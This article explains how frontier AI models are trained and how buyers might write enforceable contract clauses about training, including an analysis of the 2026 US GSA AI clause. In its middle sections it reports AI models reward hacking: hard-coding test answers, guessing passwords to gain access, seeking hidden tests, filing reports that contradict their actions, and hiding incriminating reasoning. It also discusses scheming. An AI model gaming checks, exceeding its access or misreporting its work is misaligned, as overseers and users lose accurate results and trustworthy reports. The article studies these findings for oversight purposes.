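# Writing verifiable clauses about model training practices into AI contracts

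## How frontier models are trained and sold

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Only a few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and governments, banks and other firms buy access under contract. A training clause is a term in such a contract about how the developer made the model, rather than how the model behaves after purchase. It might forbid the developer to reward the model for results alone, or require training that discourages lying. Buyers have reason to want these clauses because a model can pass their tests and still behave differently elsewhere. A term is verifiable if someone can prove a breach to a court or arbitrator at acceptable cost. Training clauses are hard to verify because most of the evidence of a breach is on the developer's own computers.

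### From raw text to a finished model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. Training adjusts the weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio through the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but does not yet work well as an assistant.

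Post-training turns the base model into something a customer would pay for. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate chosen examples, such as good answers to questions or recordings of programming sessions. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model makes its own attempts and each one gets a score. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes this order for a model whose weights anyone can download. Its developer fine-tuned the model partly on full records of coding work, with every edit and test result, and then ran a short stage of reinforcement learning. An objective check set the score if the task had one, and otherwise a second model trained to judge answers did.

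Developers alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them, and they often keep fine-tuning a model after release. A product name can therefore cover several versions of a model, each with a slightly different training history.

### How a grader scores one small task

Suppose the task is to write a short program that finds the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle number of the sorted list, or the average of the two middle numbers if the list has an even length. The developer packages the task with the tools the model may use and a reward function, or grader, which is the code or model that scores attempts. This package is a training environment. An attempt and its score make up an episode.

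Suppose the grader holds four tests that the model cannot see. The list 3, 1, 2 should give 2, and the list 7 should give 7. The list 4, 1, 3, 2 should give 2.5, and the list 10, 2, 8, 4 should give 6. The model writes a program that sorts the list and returns the number just past the halfway point. The grader runs the program in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer where bad code can do no damage. The program passes the first two tests but fails the other two, returning 3 and 8.

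The developer decides in advance how to score that attempt. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a system for training models to write code, uses the share of tests passed, so the attempt would earn 0.5. *Orchard* (2026), an open-source framework for training AI agents, starts with a reward of 1 only if the final code passes the whole hidden test suite, so the attempt would earn 0. Using only this score, the training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring attempts more likely, and repeats this over many episodes.

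Both of these graders are outcome-based: they score only the end result of an attempt. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the simplest version as

$$R_{\text{out}}(x, y) = \mathbf{1}\{\text{Verifier}(x, y) = \text{correct}\}$$

where $x$ is the task, $y$ is the final answer, and the reward is 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. Process-based supervision scores the steps as well. Its reward is a sum, $\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$, in which $r_t$ is the score for step $t$ of an attempt with $T$ steps.

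Suppose two further attempts at the median task both pass all four tests. In the first, the model identifies that lists of even length need separate treatment, writes a few tests of its own, finds a mistake and fixes it. In the second, it writes a half-remembered formula that happens to be right, and stops. An outcome-based grader gives each attempt 1. A process-based grader that awards one point each for deliberately handling the even case, writing tests and acting on a failed test would give the first attempt 3 and the second 0. *Orchard* adds a process-based reward for this reason. A separate AI model reads the whole record of an attempt and scores seven aspects of how the agent worked, such as whether it wrote tests that reproduce the problem. The scoring is as independent as possible of whether the final code passed.

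Process-based supervision has both advantages and drawbacks compared with outcome-based supervision. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that outcome rewards take little effort to collect where a checker exists but don't show which step went wrong, while process rewards give fuller feedback but take more effort to collect and are easier to exploit if the developer specifies them badly. Developers can also combine the two, so a buyer who asks which method produced a model may well be told that both were used.

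### Reward hacking, reasoning text and scheming

If the model can find the file that holds the four tests, it can also pass them by writing a program that recognises those four lists and returns the expected answers. The program scores full marks but is useless for any other list. Getting a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend is called reward hacking. *CodeForge-MA* reports that its model repeatedly produced very short programs that exploited odd cases in automatically generated tests, until the developers added a penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behaviour.

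Commercial developers have the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the long safety document released with the two models, describes some training environments in which the model had to operate an ordinary computer screen. A few opened on a login page without supplying a password, and the model scored higher when it guessed a common one, such as "admin123". In coding environments, Anthropic's screening flagged attempts to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, depending on the model. Such attempts were rewarded far less often. In one large family of coding environments, Mythos 5.1 cheated and earned a reward for it in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models.

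Much of what developers know about such behaviour comes from the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer or action. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to produce this text, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The text can reveal what a model is doing; for example, the model may write that it is looking for the test file. But training also shapes the text, and it is imperfect evidence of the model's reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better able to control its chain of thought than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to put incriminating information there.

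Honesty training is meant to make a model state what it believes and report its own misconduct. In the median example, it would favour a model that hands over the four-answer program and admits what it does over one that calls it a working solution. Anthropic measures the share of episodes in which a model's closing report contradicts what the model did. On a shared set of environments, the rate was 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest model in the comparison, and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The classifier flags only clear-cut cases, so these figures are probably lower bounds.

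Scheming is more serious. A model schemes when it pursues hidden goals while pretending to share those of its developer or user. A model that hard-codes four answers is not necessarily scheming, since it may have no aim beyond the score.

Some researchers nevertheless think training choices affect the chance of scheming. A grader that checks only results will reward anything that passes the check, so a model may learn to attend to the grader instead of the task. Scheming would require much the same skill, since a model would have to work out what an overseer looks for and appear to provide it. Honesty training could backfire in a similar way, because a grader that catches only clumsy lies leaves skilful ones in place. There is evidence for parts of this account. At the start of Mythos 5.1's reinforcement learning, the model reasoned in most of the longer coding episodes about a grader that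 its instructions had not mentioned. It also guessed passwords in environments that had never rewarded doing so. It is much less certain that gaming graders leads to hidden goals. Anthropic's monitoring of the model's use inside the company found no long-running strategic deception, though that is what such monitoring would be most likely to miss.

### From the developer to the buyer

A developer trains one model and sells it to every customer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products that share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse and is open to all users, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A buyer who wants a say over training is therefore asking to influence a process that serves every other customer too and is normally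 finished by the time the buyer signs.

Buyers often get models through other companies instead of directly from the developer. On the day of that launch, Microsoft (2026) announced that it was offering the same models on Foundry, its cloud platform. Resellers and integrators may also be involved. An integrator builds a system around a model, with filters, a user interface and connections to the customer's data, and the buyer tests the whole system. That system may contain more than one model. When Fable 5.1's safeguards stop a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model answers instead, so a clause about how Fable 5.1 was trained would not cover every answer the buyer gets. The seller may not have trained any of these models and may not hold the training records.

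In the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Governments Should Purchase AI to Ensure Fair, Transparent, and Accountable Use* (2026), Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari report that US states often adopt a contract another state has already negotiated, which saves effort and ties many governments to the same terms. States also acquire AI when they renew older software contracts that now include AI features. In the AI contracts Kim and Kesari analysed from California, Florida and Utah, 77% of provisions were boilerplate and 5.3% dealt with any kind of transparency. Some of these contracts run for a decade or more.

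Public documents do little to fill the gap. Anthropic's card for the 5.1 models runs to more than 200 pages, but its account of the training process has only one sentence on post-training. A later chapter openly describes what went wrong in particular environments. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences in the next version's training summary. European law requires a separate disclosure. OpenAI's, the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), lists kinds of data, broad size ranges (more than 10 trillion tokens of text, a token being a word or part of a word) and the company's policy on web crawling, but nothing on rewards or graders.

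| | What the buyer sees | What the developer sees | What neither may know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Broad categories and size ranges | The datasets and the filters | What the model learned from any one part |
| Environments and graders | Whatever the developer chooses to publish | The tasks, tools and grader code | Flaws that nobody has found yet |
| Episodes | A few summary rates | Logged attempts and scores, with other AI models doing much of the reading | Cheating that the screening missed |
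| Chain of thought | Often a summary, or nothing | The full text | Whether the text reflects what produced the answer |
| Finished model | Its answers and actions | The same, plus the weights and internal activity | How it acts when it takes itself to be unobserved |

The last column matters when drafting a clause because a developer can be wrong about its own training. After the password guessing came to light, Anthropic audited every computer-use environment in its training mix and found that around half either encouraged hacking or made it easy. The company had tested new environments before using them, but with older, weaker models that could not find some of the tricks, and it had not retested older environments when its testing improved. It removed the faulty environments from future training runs. If a buyer had asked before the audit for a promise that no environment rewarded unauthorised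 access, Anthropic could have made that false promise in good faith.

### Four kinds of contract statement

How much an honest mistake matters depends partly on the kind of statement the seller made. Four terms recur in these contracts, though usage varies between legal systems and drafters. A representation is a statement of past or present fact that one party makes to persuade the other to sign, for example that no grader scored the model's chain of thought. A warranty is a promise that a statement is true or will stay true, and the seller is generally liable if it turns out to be false, even if the seller believed it. A covenant is a promise to do or not do something while the contract runs, such as to keep grader code for five years. A specification describes what the seller must deliver, and can set either how the seller makes it or how it must perform.

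A covenant cannot change how an existing model was trained. It can govern what the developer keeps and discloses, and what it does in later updates, but claims about the original training have to take the form of a representation, a warranty or a specification that the finished model either meets or fails.

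## What makes a promise about training enforceable

A warranty about past training gives the buyer a claim if the statement is false, but the buyer still has to prove it is false. Economists and lawyers have studied this problem for decades, mostly in contracts for things like coal, beer and building work. Much of what they found applies to model training, though buyers of AI models face some additional difficulties.

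### What a party can see and what it can prove

Economists call a fact observable if the parties to a contract can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to a court. *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2006) quotes an example from the economist Oliver Hart about one of his own books. Anyone can read the book and judge its quality. But if Hart's royalties had depended on quality, neither he nor his publisher could easily have proved that the book did or didn't meet an agreed standard. They based the royalties on sales instead.

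This difficulty leaves gaps in contracts. *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Hart and Moore, 1988) explains that the parties may be unable to describe future events in enough detail for a court to tell which one happened. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) gives the example of a power plant that locates next to a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, and nobody knows in advance which will matter. Ten years later, the problem turns out to be ash. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the mine may be within its rights to supply it. The plant has no good alternative nearby, so the mine can charge a high price for switching to low-ash coal. In work that began in 1983, Hart and Sanford Grossman concluded that it matters a great deal who has the right to decide what the contract leaves open. They called this right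 the residual control right, and it belongs to the owner of the asset.

A contract that requires "honest training" is incomplete in the same way as one that requires "pure coal". The buyer cannot list in advance every way a grader might reward deception, and because the developer owns the graders, the developer decides everything the contract leaves out. A power plant that buys coal can solve this problem by buying the mine. A bank or a government department is unlikely to buy a frontier developer, but it could fine-tune an open-weight model itself and control that stage of the training.

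The buyer of a model is also worse off than the power plant because it cannot see the training. In Hart's formal models, both parties can see what the contract left out, and their only difficulty is convincing an outsider. A training clause therefore has to let someone inspect the training, because otherwise no one can prove anything about it.

Hart and Moore (1998), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, acknowledged that the theory had been under attack for weak foundations almost since it began, and offered a new model in reply. Scott and Triantis object, more practically, that economists treat verifiability as yes-or-no. Courts choose between the evidence that each side brings rather than investigating the facts themselves. In a contract case, the side with the burden of proof only has to show that its version is more likely than not, and the law can shift that burden. For instance,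 if a shipper hands goods to the first of two carriers in good condition and they arrive damaged, the second carrier has to show that the damage did not happen in its hands.

Scott and Triantis use a small example to show that even unreliable enforcement can be worth having. A seller can finish a product with an ordinary or a premium veneer. The premium veneer costs $200 more to make and is worth $400 more to the buyer, so the contract requires it and sets damages at $400. By the time of a trial the buyer has used the product, and the experts disagree about its original condition. Suppose a court would hold the seller liable 75% of the time after an ordinary veneer, and slightly less than 25% of the time after a premium one. The seller then expects to pay $300 for cheating and a little under $100 for complying, so complying saves more than the $200 it costs. More generally, the seller complies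 if

$$(p_b - p_c)\,D > c$$

where $p_b$ is the chance of liability after a breach, $p_c$ is the chance of liability after compliance, $D$ is the damages and $c$ is the extra cost of complying. If the two sides together spend $100 on evidence, the term is still worth including, because the better veneer adds $200 to their joint gain.

For a promise about training, $p_b$ and $p_c$ may be very close if the model's answers are the only evidence. A model that lies to a customer could come from careless training or from careful training that didn't work. If a court cannot tell these apart, the left-hand side is zero however large the damages are.

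### Precise rules and vague standards

Parties can define a contract term precisely when they write it or leave its meaning to be settled in a dispute. A precise rule, such as a requirement that a part weigh ten pounds, takes more work to negotiate but leaves a court with little to decide. A vague standard, such as a requirement that the part be of merchantable quality, is easy to write, but in a dispute the court has to decide what counts as evidence of quality before it can ask whether the part has it. Scott and Triantis call this kind of evidence a proxy, and they describe the choice between rules and standards as a choice about who picks the proxy and when.

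Training clauses vary in precision. The most precise specify a piece of evidence, such as a signed list of every grader used in the final training run. Less precise clauses state a fact, for example that no grader read the model's chain of thought. The vaguest require reasonable care to avoid rewarding deception.

According to Scott and Triantis, parties should prefer a precise term if what they know at signing matters more than what may happen later, and a standard if the right proxy depends on future events. This favours precise terms for a model that already exists, because the training is over and the developer knows far more about its graders than a court will. Promises about later versions are harder to make precise, because training methods change quickly and some government contracts run for a decade. But Scott and Triantis assume that both sides are equally informed when they sign.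 A developer that knows its own training history can offer a precise promise that it already meets, and the buyer may not realise how little the promise covers.

Precise terms also go out of date. In *Eastern Air Lines v. Gulf Oil* (1975), which Scott and Triantis discuss, the parties had linked the price of jet fuel to a published price for one type of crude oil. Government regulation then stopped the published price from following the market, and the court declined to choose a replacement. The parties could have avoided the problem by adding "or any other appropriate index". A clause that bans a training algorithm by name has the same weakness, and a drafter could extend the ban to methods with the same effect.

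### Promises to make an effort

Sellers who cannot guarantee a result often promise effort instead. Scott and Triantis found "best efforts" terms in 4,328 of the 24,965 contracts in a University of Missouri database, or about 17%. It isn't clear that courts treat variants such as "reasonable efforts" and "commercially reasonable efforts" differently. Some courts have read "best efforts" as little more than good faith, while others have required reasonable diligence. One scholar who reviewed litigated cases concluded that courts generally accepted any effort above zero. Effort wording also appears in AI purchasing terms, including the US federal AI clause of 2026.

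Best-efforts clauses are easier to enforce if a court has something to compare the effort with. In *Bloor v. Falstaff* (1978), the brewer Falstaff had bought most of a rival's distribution network. It had agreed to pay 50 cents for every barrel sold over six years and to use its best efforts to keep sales high. When the seller sued, the judge compared Falstaff's performance with the sales of two similar brewers, Rheingold and Schaefer, whose figures were readily available. AI developers publish very little about their graders, so a court would struggle to make the same comparison between, say, OpenAI and Google.

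The alternative is to measure a company's efforts against its own usual practice. The law firm Quinn Emanuel calls such clauses "inward-facing" and notes that there is little case law on commercially reasonable efforts because parties often settle in private. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026) is a major exception. Johnson & Johnson had bought Auris, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion and promised up to $2.35 billion more if the products reached certain milestones. It had to pursue the regulatory milestones as it usually would for "priority medical device products" of similar commercial potential.

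According to the law firm Potter Anderson's summary of *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, Johnson & Johnson made the Auris robot compete with one of its own for resources and changed employees' incentives so that they no longer rewarded the milestones. The trial court compared this with the company's treatment of another priority device and found a breach. Johnson & Johnson pointed to ten factors, such as safety and profitability, that the contract allowed it to consider. The Supreme Court replied that these factors let the company choose among reasonable routes to the milestones, but not undermine the milestones for the sake of other business goals. The court partially reversed the decision on a different point, and the final judgment was about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the former shareholders.

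A developer could similarly promise to check for rewarded deception as thoroughly as it checks for faults that would hurt the model's coding ability. A court could then compare the two kinds of check, provided both left records. A promise to follow the developer's usual practice is weaker, because that practice may be poor. Anthropic, for example, routinely tested new training environments and still missed many that encouraged hacking. Enforcement is also expensive. The Auris trial took ten days, which is worthwhile in a dispute over a billion dollars but probably not in one over a departmental software subscription.

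The contract tied the milestones to one regulatory pathway, which the regulator then closed for the robot's first use. The trial court held that Johnson & Johnson had to try another pathway. The Supreme Court reversed that part of the ruling because the parties could have foreseen the change and written a term for it. A buyer who wants a training promise to still apply after a change of method should therefore say so in the contract.

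The Supreme Court also upheld a finding of fraud because Johnson & Johnson's chief executive had called one milestone "highly certain" without disclosing an investigation into a patient's death that could delay it. A developer that knowingly or recklessly misdescribes its training to win a sale could face a similar claim. A developer that was honestly unaware of a faulty training environment probably would not, so the buyer would need a warranty for that case.

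### Who answers for a bad method

A design specification states how to do the work and permits no deviation, while a performance specification states the result and leaves the method to the contractor. A contract can contain both, as in the Federal Circuit's *Balfour Beatty Construction, LLC v. GSA* (2025), a dispute over a utility plant for the US government. A drawing required the builder to match the existing foundations, which were 18 inches thick, and the court treated this as a design specification. It treated the ventilation requirements as a performance specification, so the builder had to pay the extra cost when generators that met them turned out to be too large for the building.

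The distinction matters because a buyer who dictates the design is generally responsible for its defects. This rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Spearin* (1918). Spearin had agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard following the government's plans, which required him to move a section of sewer and fixed its dimensions, materials and location. He did so, and the government accepted the work. About a year later, heavy rain and a high tide burst the new section and flooded the site. A dam in a connecting sewer, which neither side had known about, had diverted most of the water into the new section.

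Restoring the sewer would have cost an estimated $3,875. Spearin refused to continue unless the government made the sewers safe or took responsibility for any further damage, and the government cancelled the contract. The Court sided with Spearin because the government had prescribed the sewer and so had implicitly warranted that it would be adequate. General clauses in the contract required the builder to examine the site, check the plans and take responsibility for the work, but they did not remove this warranty. The Court upheld Spearin's award of $141,180.86.

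Suppose a bank commissions a custom model and requires the developer to penalise every false statement that a particular grader detects. The developer does so, and the model learns to tell only the lies that the grader misses. If a court applied *Spearin*, the developer could argue that it had followed the bank's plan and that the plan was at fault. A general promise to deliver a trustworthy model might not shift the loss back to the developer.

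It is uncertain how far a court would extend a rule about government construction to model training, but courts use the rule regularly. The Federal Circuit restated it in *Sheffield Korte Joint Venture v. Secretary of the Army* (2025), two months after *Balfour Beatty*. The risk is greatest for custom training and for instructions about future versions. It is much lower for a buyer who gets a warranty about an existing model, because the developer chose the training method and is only describing it. Prohibitions are harder to classify. A ban on scoring the chain of thought is definite enough to look like a design specification, but it leaves almost everything else about the training to the developer.

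### Paying for what the buyer can measure

Under a performance specification, the developer chooses the method and bears the risk that it fails. The specification also needs a measurable result, which can distort the developer's effort. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduces the problem with proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and other things the tests didn't cover. Some teachers also cheated. In 1989, one in South Carolina gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

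Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a home-improvement contract shows how strong this effect can be. The contractor divides effort between care, $t_1$, which nobody can measure, and finishing on time, $t_2$, which the homeowner can measure with some error. The homeowner pays

$$S = \alpha x + \beta, \qquad x = \mu(t_2) + \varepsilon$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed fee, $x$ is measured timeliness, $\alpha$ is the bonus for each unit of it, $\mu$ is the effect of effort on timeliness and $\varepsilon$ is random error. Two assumptions do most of the work. A job done without any care is worth nothing to the homeowner, and the contractor's cost depends only on total effort, $t_1 + t_2$. The contractor is also willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus.

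If $\alpha$ is zero, the contractor has no reason to favour either task and will divide the time as the homeowner asks. If $\alpha$ is positive, only time spent on speed earns a bonus, though an hour of either task takes the same effort. The contractor then puts all the effort into speed, and the job becomes worthless. The best contract therefore pays a fixed fee with no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

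In an AI contract, the measured task might be making the AI score well on an honesty test, and the unmeasured task making it honest everywhere else. A large bonus for the score would encourage the developer to train for the test. The real situation is less extreme than the economic model, since developers have other reasons to want honest products and a partly honest AI still has some value. Training for the test may also make it easier to achieve honesty elsewhere, and Holmstrom and Milgrom show that bonuses become more attractive when the two tasks are related in this way. Whether they are probably depends on the test, and one that catches only clumsy lies could make honesty elsewhere harder to achieve.

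Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that restrictions can replace incentives. An employer who cannot measure an employee's main work can still limit what else the employee does on company time. An AI contract could similarly ban training the model on the buyer's acceptance tests. This would remove one way for the model to look honest, though it wouldn't make the model honest. The developer's data lists could show whether the developer complied.

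### A six-part test for a training clause

A drafter can turn these problems into a test with six parts: object, condition, evidence, checker, tolerance and consequence. The object is what the promise covers, which needs careful definition because a product name can refer to several versions of a model. The condition is what has to be true of the object. Evidence and a checker are necessary because the buyer cannot see the training. The tolerance is how much deviation the contract allows. A promise with no tolerance may be impossible to keep, since even the best of the Claude models Anthropic compared sometimes earned a reward by cheating. The consequence is what the developer owes after a breach, and its size has to reflect how likely a breach is to be detected.

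Real clauses often leave out several parts. In a sample warranty from Texas Bar Practice's *Contract Considerations for AI Vendors*, the supplier promises that the system's design includes "sufficient" tools for a person to understand and explain its output. The object is reasonably clear, but the condition is vague because a machine-learning engineer and a judge may need very different tools. The warranty doesn't specify any evidence, checker, tolerance or consequence. Another sample clause requires the supplier to hand over documentation, but only if a regulator asks the customer to verify its own legal compliance. Either party can end the contract on 30 days' notice, but doing so doesn't compensate a dissatisfied customer.

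"The model shall be trained to be honest" does worse.

| Part | What the clause has to settle | "The model shall be trained to be honest" |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Which versions and training stages it covers | "The model", with no version or stage |
| Condition | What has to be true | Ambiguous between a method and a result |
| Evidence | Which records or tests would show it | Missing |
| Checker | Who examines the evidence, and with what access | Missing |
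| Tolerance | How much deviation is acceptable | Missing |
| Consequence | What the developer owes after a breach | Missing, so the general law of damages applies |

The condition is ambiguous about whether it covers the training method or the result. If it covers the method, a developer could satisfy it with a few hours of honesty training that had no effect. If it covers the result, a single lie might be a breach. The developer would argue for the first reading and the buyer for the second. Whichever reading the court chose, it would need a proxy for honesty, and it would have no equivalent of Rheingold and Schaefer to use.

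Few buyers will be able to negotiate all six parts. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for public buyers, suggests that buyers of off-the-shelf products start by comparing the vendor's standard terms with their own requirements, and warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail. A buyer with limited bargaining power should probably press for evidence first. A court can interpret "the model", choose a proxy for a vague condition, decide whether a deviation is serious and calculate damages, though slowly and unpredictably. But it can order a developer to hand over grader code and logged episodes only if the developer has kept them.

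## The US federal AI clause of 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other US federal agencies use to buy goods and services. In 2026 it wrote a standard clause for purchases of large language models, numbered 552.239-7001, which took effect on October 19. Much of the clause is about protecting government data, but one sentence requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model to give accurate and objective answers to factual questions. GSA has more bargaining power than most buyers, so the terms it got to support this duty give some idea of what buyers can currently get.

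The duty goes back to a July 2025 executive order that requires agencies to buy only AI models that follow "unbiased AI principles", as the FedScoop reporter K. Sophie Will explains in *‘Hallelujah’* (2026).

### Three versions of one duty

GSA published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. It required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the system's development and monitoring followed two principles: truthfulness, which included acknowledging uncertainty, and political neutrality.

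GSA published a second draft on June 17, in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). In *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, the lawyers Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) identify this duty as the one area where the June draft was stricter. GSA had dropped the words "commercial efforts", so contractors had to "ensure" compliance. Both drafts banned contractors from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into the model's answers, but the June draft listed ways of doing so, including "training data selection" and "fine-tuning".

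GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and issued the final text at the end of September. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), GSA removed the ban on ideological judgments and replaced the truthfulness principle with a duty to make reasonable efforts. The clause is a class deviation, so it remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking.

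The final wording is in one way less useful for verifying training than the June draft. The draft used the very vague term "ideological judgments", but it banned inserting them through data selection or fine-tuning, so a court would at least have known which records to examine. The final duty refers to training in general and doesn't mention data, rewards or graders. It also concerns accuracy rather than honesty, and a model can get its facts right and still lie about having cheated on a task.

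The sentence is also awkwardly drafted. It ends with a requirement that the contractor "must acknowledge uncertainty" where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, whereas the earlier drafts applied this requirement to the model. A court would probably apply the phrase to the model, but would still have to decide whether it is an absolute requirement or only a duty to make reasonable efforts.

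The March draft also said that the system must not refuse requests because of the contractor's or supplier's own policies, but that this did not require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights. This disclaimer about retraining applied to refusals, not accuracy. The law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* that GSA dropped the refusal term in June, which left the disclaimer with nothing to qualify. Even without a disclaimer, a promise to make an effort in training can affect only later versions of a model.

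| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | Must "ensure" it | "Reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure for it |
| Contractor's duty regarding its suppliers | Responsible for their compliance | "Due diligence" in selecting and overseeing them | "Best efforts" at due diligence |
| Notice of the contractor's own breaches | None | Within 72 hours, for any known breach | Within 72 hours, for material breaches |
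| Suspension by the government | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Liability for decommissioning costs | No cap | Cap set by the contracting officer | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

### Documents and tests

The government can ask the contractor for documents that show compliance. The March and June drafts limited these requests to "existing commercial documentation", so contractors would not have had to write anything new. The March draft listed system cards, testing methods and known biases as examples. Will reports that the final text still lets the government request documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", even though GSA deleted the list of principles.

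Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes an exemption GSA added in June that let contractors withhold proprietary source code, model weights and trade secrets. It is unclear whether the final clause keeps it. Will's account of how the final text differs from the June draft doesn't mention the exemption, which is weak evidence that GSA kept it. The final wording matters to anyone relying on the right to documents, because the exemption would cover most of the evidence about training. Grader code is source code, and developers would probably call many of their other training methods trade secrets.

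But removing the exemption might not help much if contractors only have to hand over existing commercial documents. Developers have little commercial reason to document individual graders. Even a system card that covers post-training as briefly as Anthropic's would satisfy at least part of a request.

The government's own tests are more useful. The final text allows the government to run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, notes that the contractor must make best efforts to provide the necessary tools, and that the tests are of the system as government users get it. Testing that system matters because a separate demonstration version might behave differently.

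Under the March draft, the government could also keep its tests secret. The draft classified them as government data, which contractors were not allowed to use for training, and this would have prevented a developer from improving its score by training on the test. According to Pullin and colleagues, the June draft required the government to reveal its methods if it cited bias as grounds for action against a contractor. That is fairer to the contractor, but the government might need a new test afterwards.

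For AI agents, the final text also requires a summary of certain information the system recorded while producing an answer, such as its intermediate actions, the sources it retrieved and the model it used. The clause describes this summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The caveat is sensible, but the record of which model answered is still valuable when a product uses several models.

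### Notices, suspension and costs

A contractor has seven days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful. The report must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects it found. If a new round of reinforcement learning made a model more likely to bluff, the report should explain this. The government may therefore learn more about training from these reports than from anything it can request. But as Zava points out, the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the government may hear about it only after it has happened. A contractor that never tests an update for truthfulness may also have no decline in truthfulness to report.

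The contractor must report its own breaches within 72 hours. The June draft covered "any known non-adherence", but the final text covers only material violations, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). To report a breach of the training duty, a contractor would have to conclude that its own efforts had been unreasonable, and few companies are likely to volunteer that.

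Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the government access to the new one while the old one is still running. The access should last at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. An agency can then run the same tests on both models. If another company controls the old model's retirement date, the contractor must pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide access to the replacement as soon as it is available.

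The government's right to suspend use of the model is probably the strongest term in the clause. The March and June drafts allowed suspension until the contractor had dealt with the problem. The final text allows it "at any time", so the government doesn't have to allege or prove a breach. This right resembles Hart's residual control right, but it covers only whether agencies keep using the model, not how the developer trains it.

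The clause also makes the contractor liable for the cost of decommissioning the system if the government terminates the contract for cause. The March draft set no limit on this cost. In June GSA made the contractor liable only if it had failed to fix the problem after written notice, and left a blank for the contracting officer to enter a cap as a percentage of the contract's value. The final text caps the liability at 25% of the affected task or delivery order.

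On a $2 million order, a contractor could therefore owe at most $500,000 for decommissioning. If careless training would raise its chance of having to pay by ten percentage points, then by Scott and Triantis's formula the liability gives it a reason to spend up to $50,000 on more careful training. A frontier developer could easily spend more than that on checking its training environments. The risk of losing other government business is probably a greater incentive, and a termination for cause could also lead to other claims.

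### What industry objected to

Many companies that sell AI to the government did not train the model they sell. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, made this its main complaint about the June draft. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition argued that several terms assumed the contractor owned and operated the model, when most contractors are integrators or users with no access to the training data or the developer's internal tests. A contractor that followed every rule on configuration could still be liable for how the underlying model behaved.

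To address this, the June draft extended the duties to suppliers. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the requirements had to reach developers, operators, integrators and service providers, some of whom might not be party to the main contract. A contractor could pass the terms on to its suppliers or get a signed statement of compliance from each one. The Coalition replied that neither would work, because the major developers sell on standard terms they do not negotiate, and they do not write compliance statements for individual customers.

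The Coalition also objected to the requirement that the model "must be truthful". No current model can guarantee this, so an absolute duty would make contractors liable for a limitation of the technology. The Coalition asked for "commercially reasonable efforts" instead. It called the duty to report any breach within 72 hours excessive, since a trivial paperwork error would count. It also complained that nobody could price the decommissioning risk while the cap was blank.

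GSA accepted much of this. The revised clause requires only reasonable efforts on accuracy, limits the 72-hour duty to material violations, and specifies a figure for the cap. Contractors must now make best efforts to vet their suppliers, and can use records of those efforts to help demonstrate compliance. A GSA spokesperson told Will that the agency was using the feedback to clarify contractors' obligations and "improve commercial workability".

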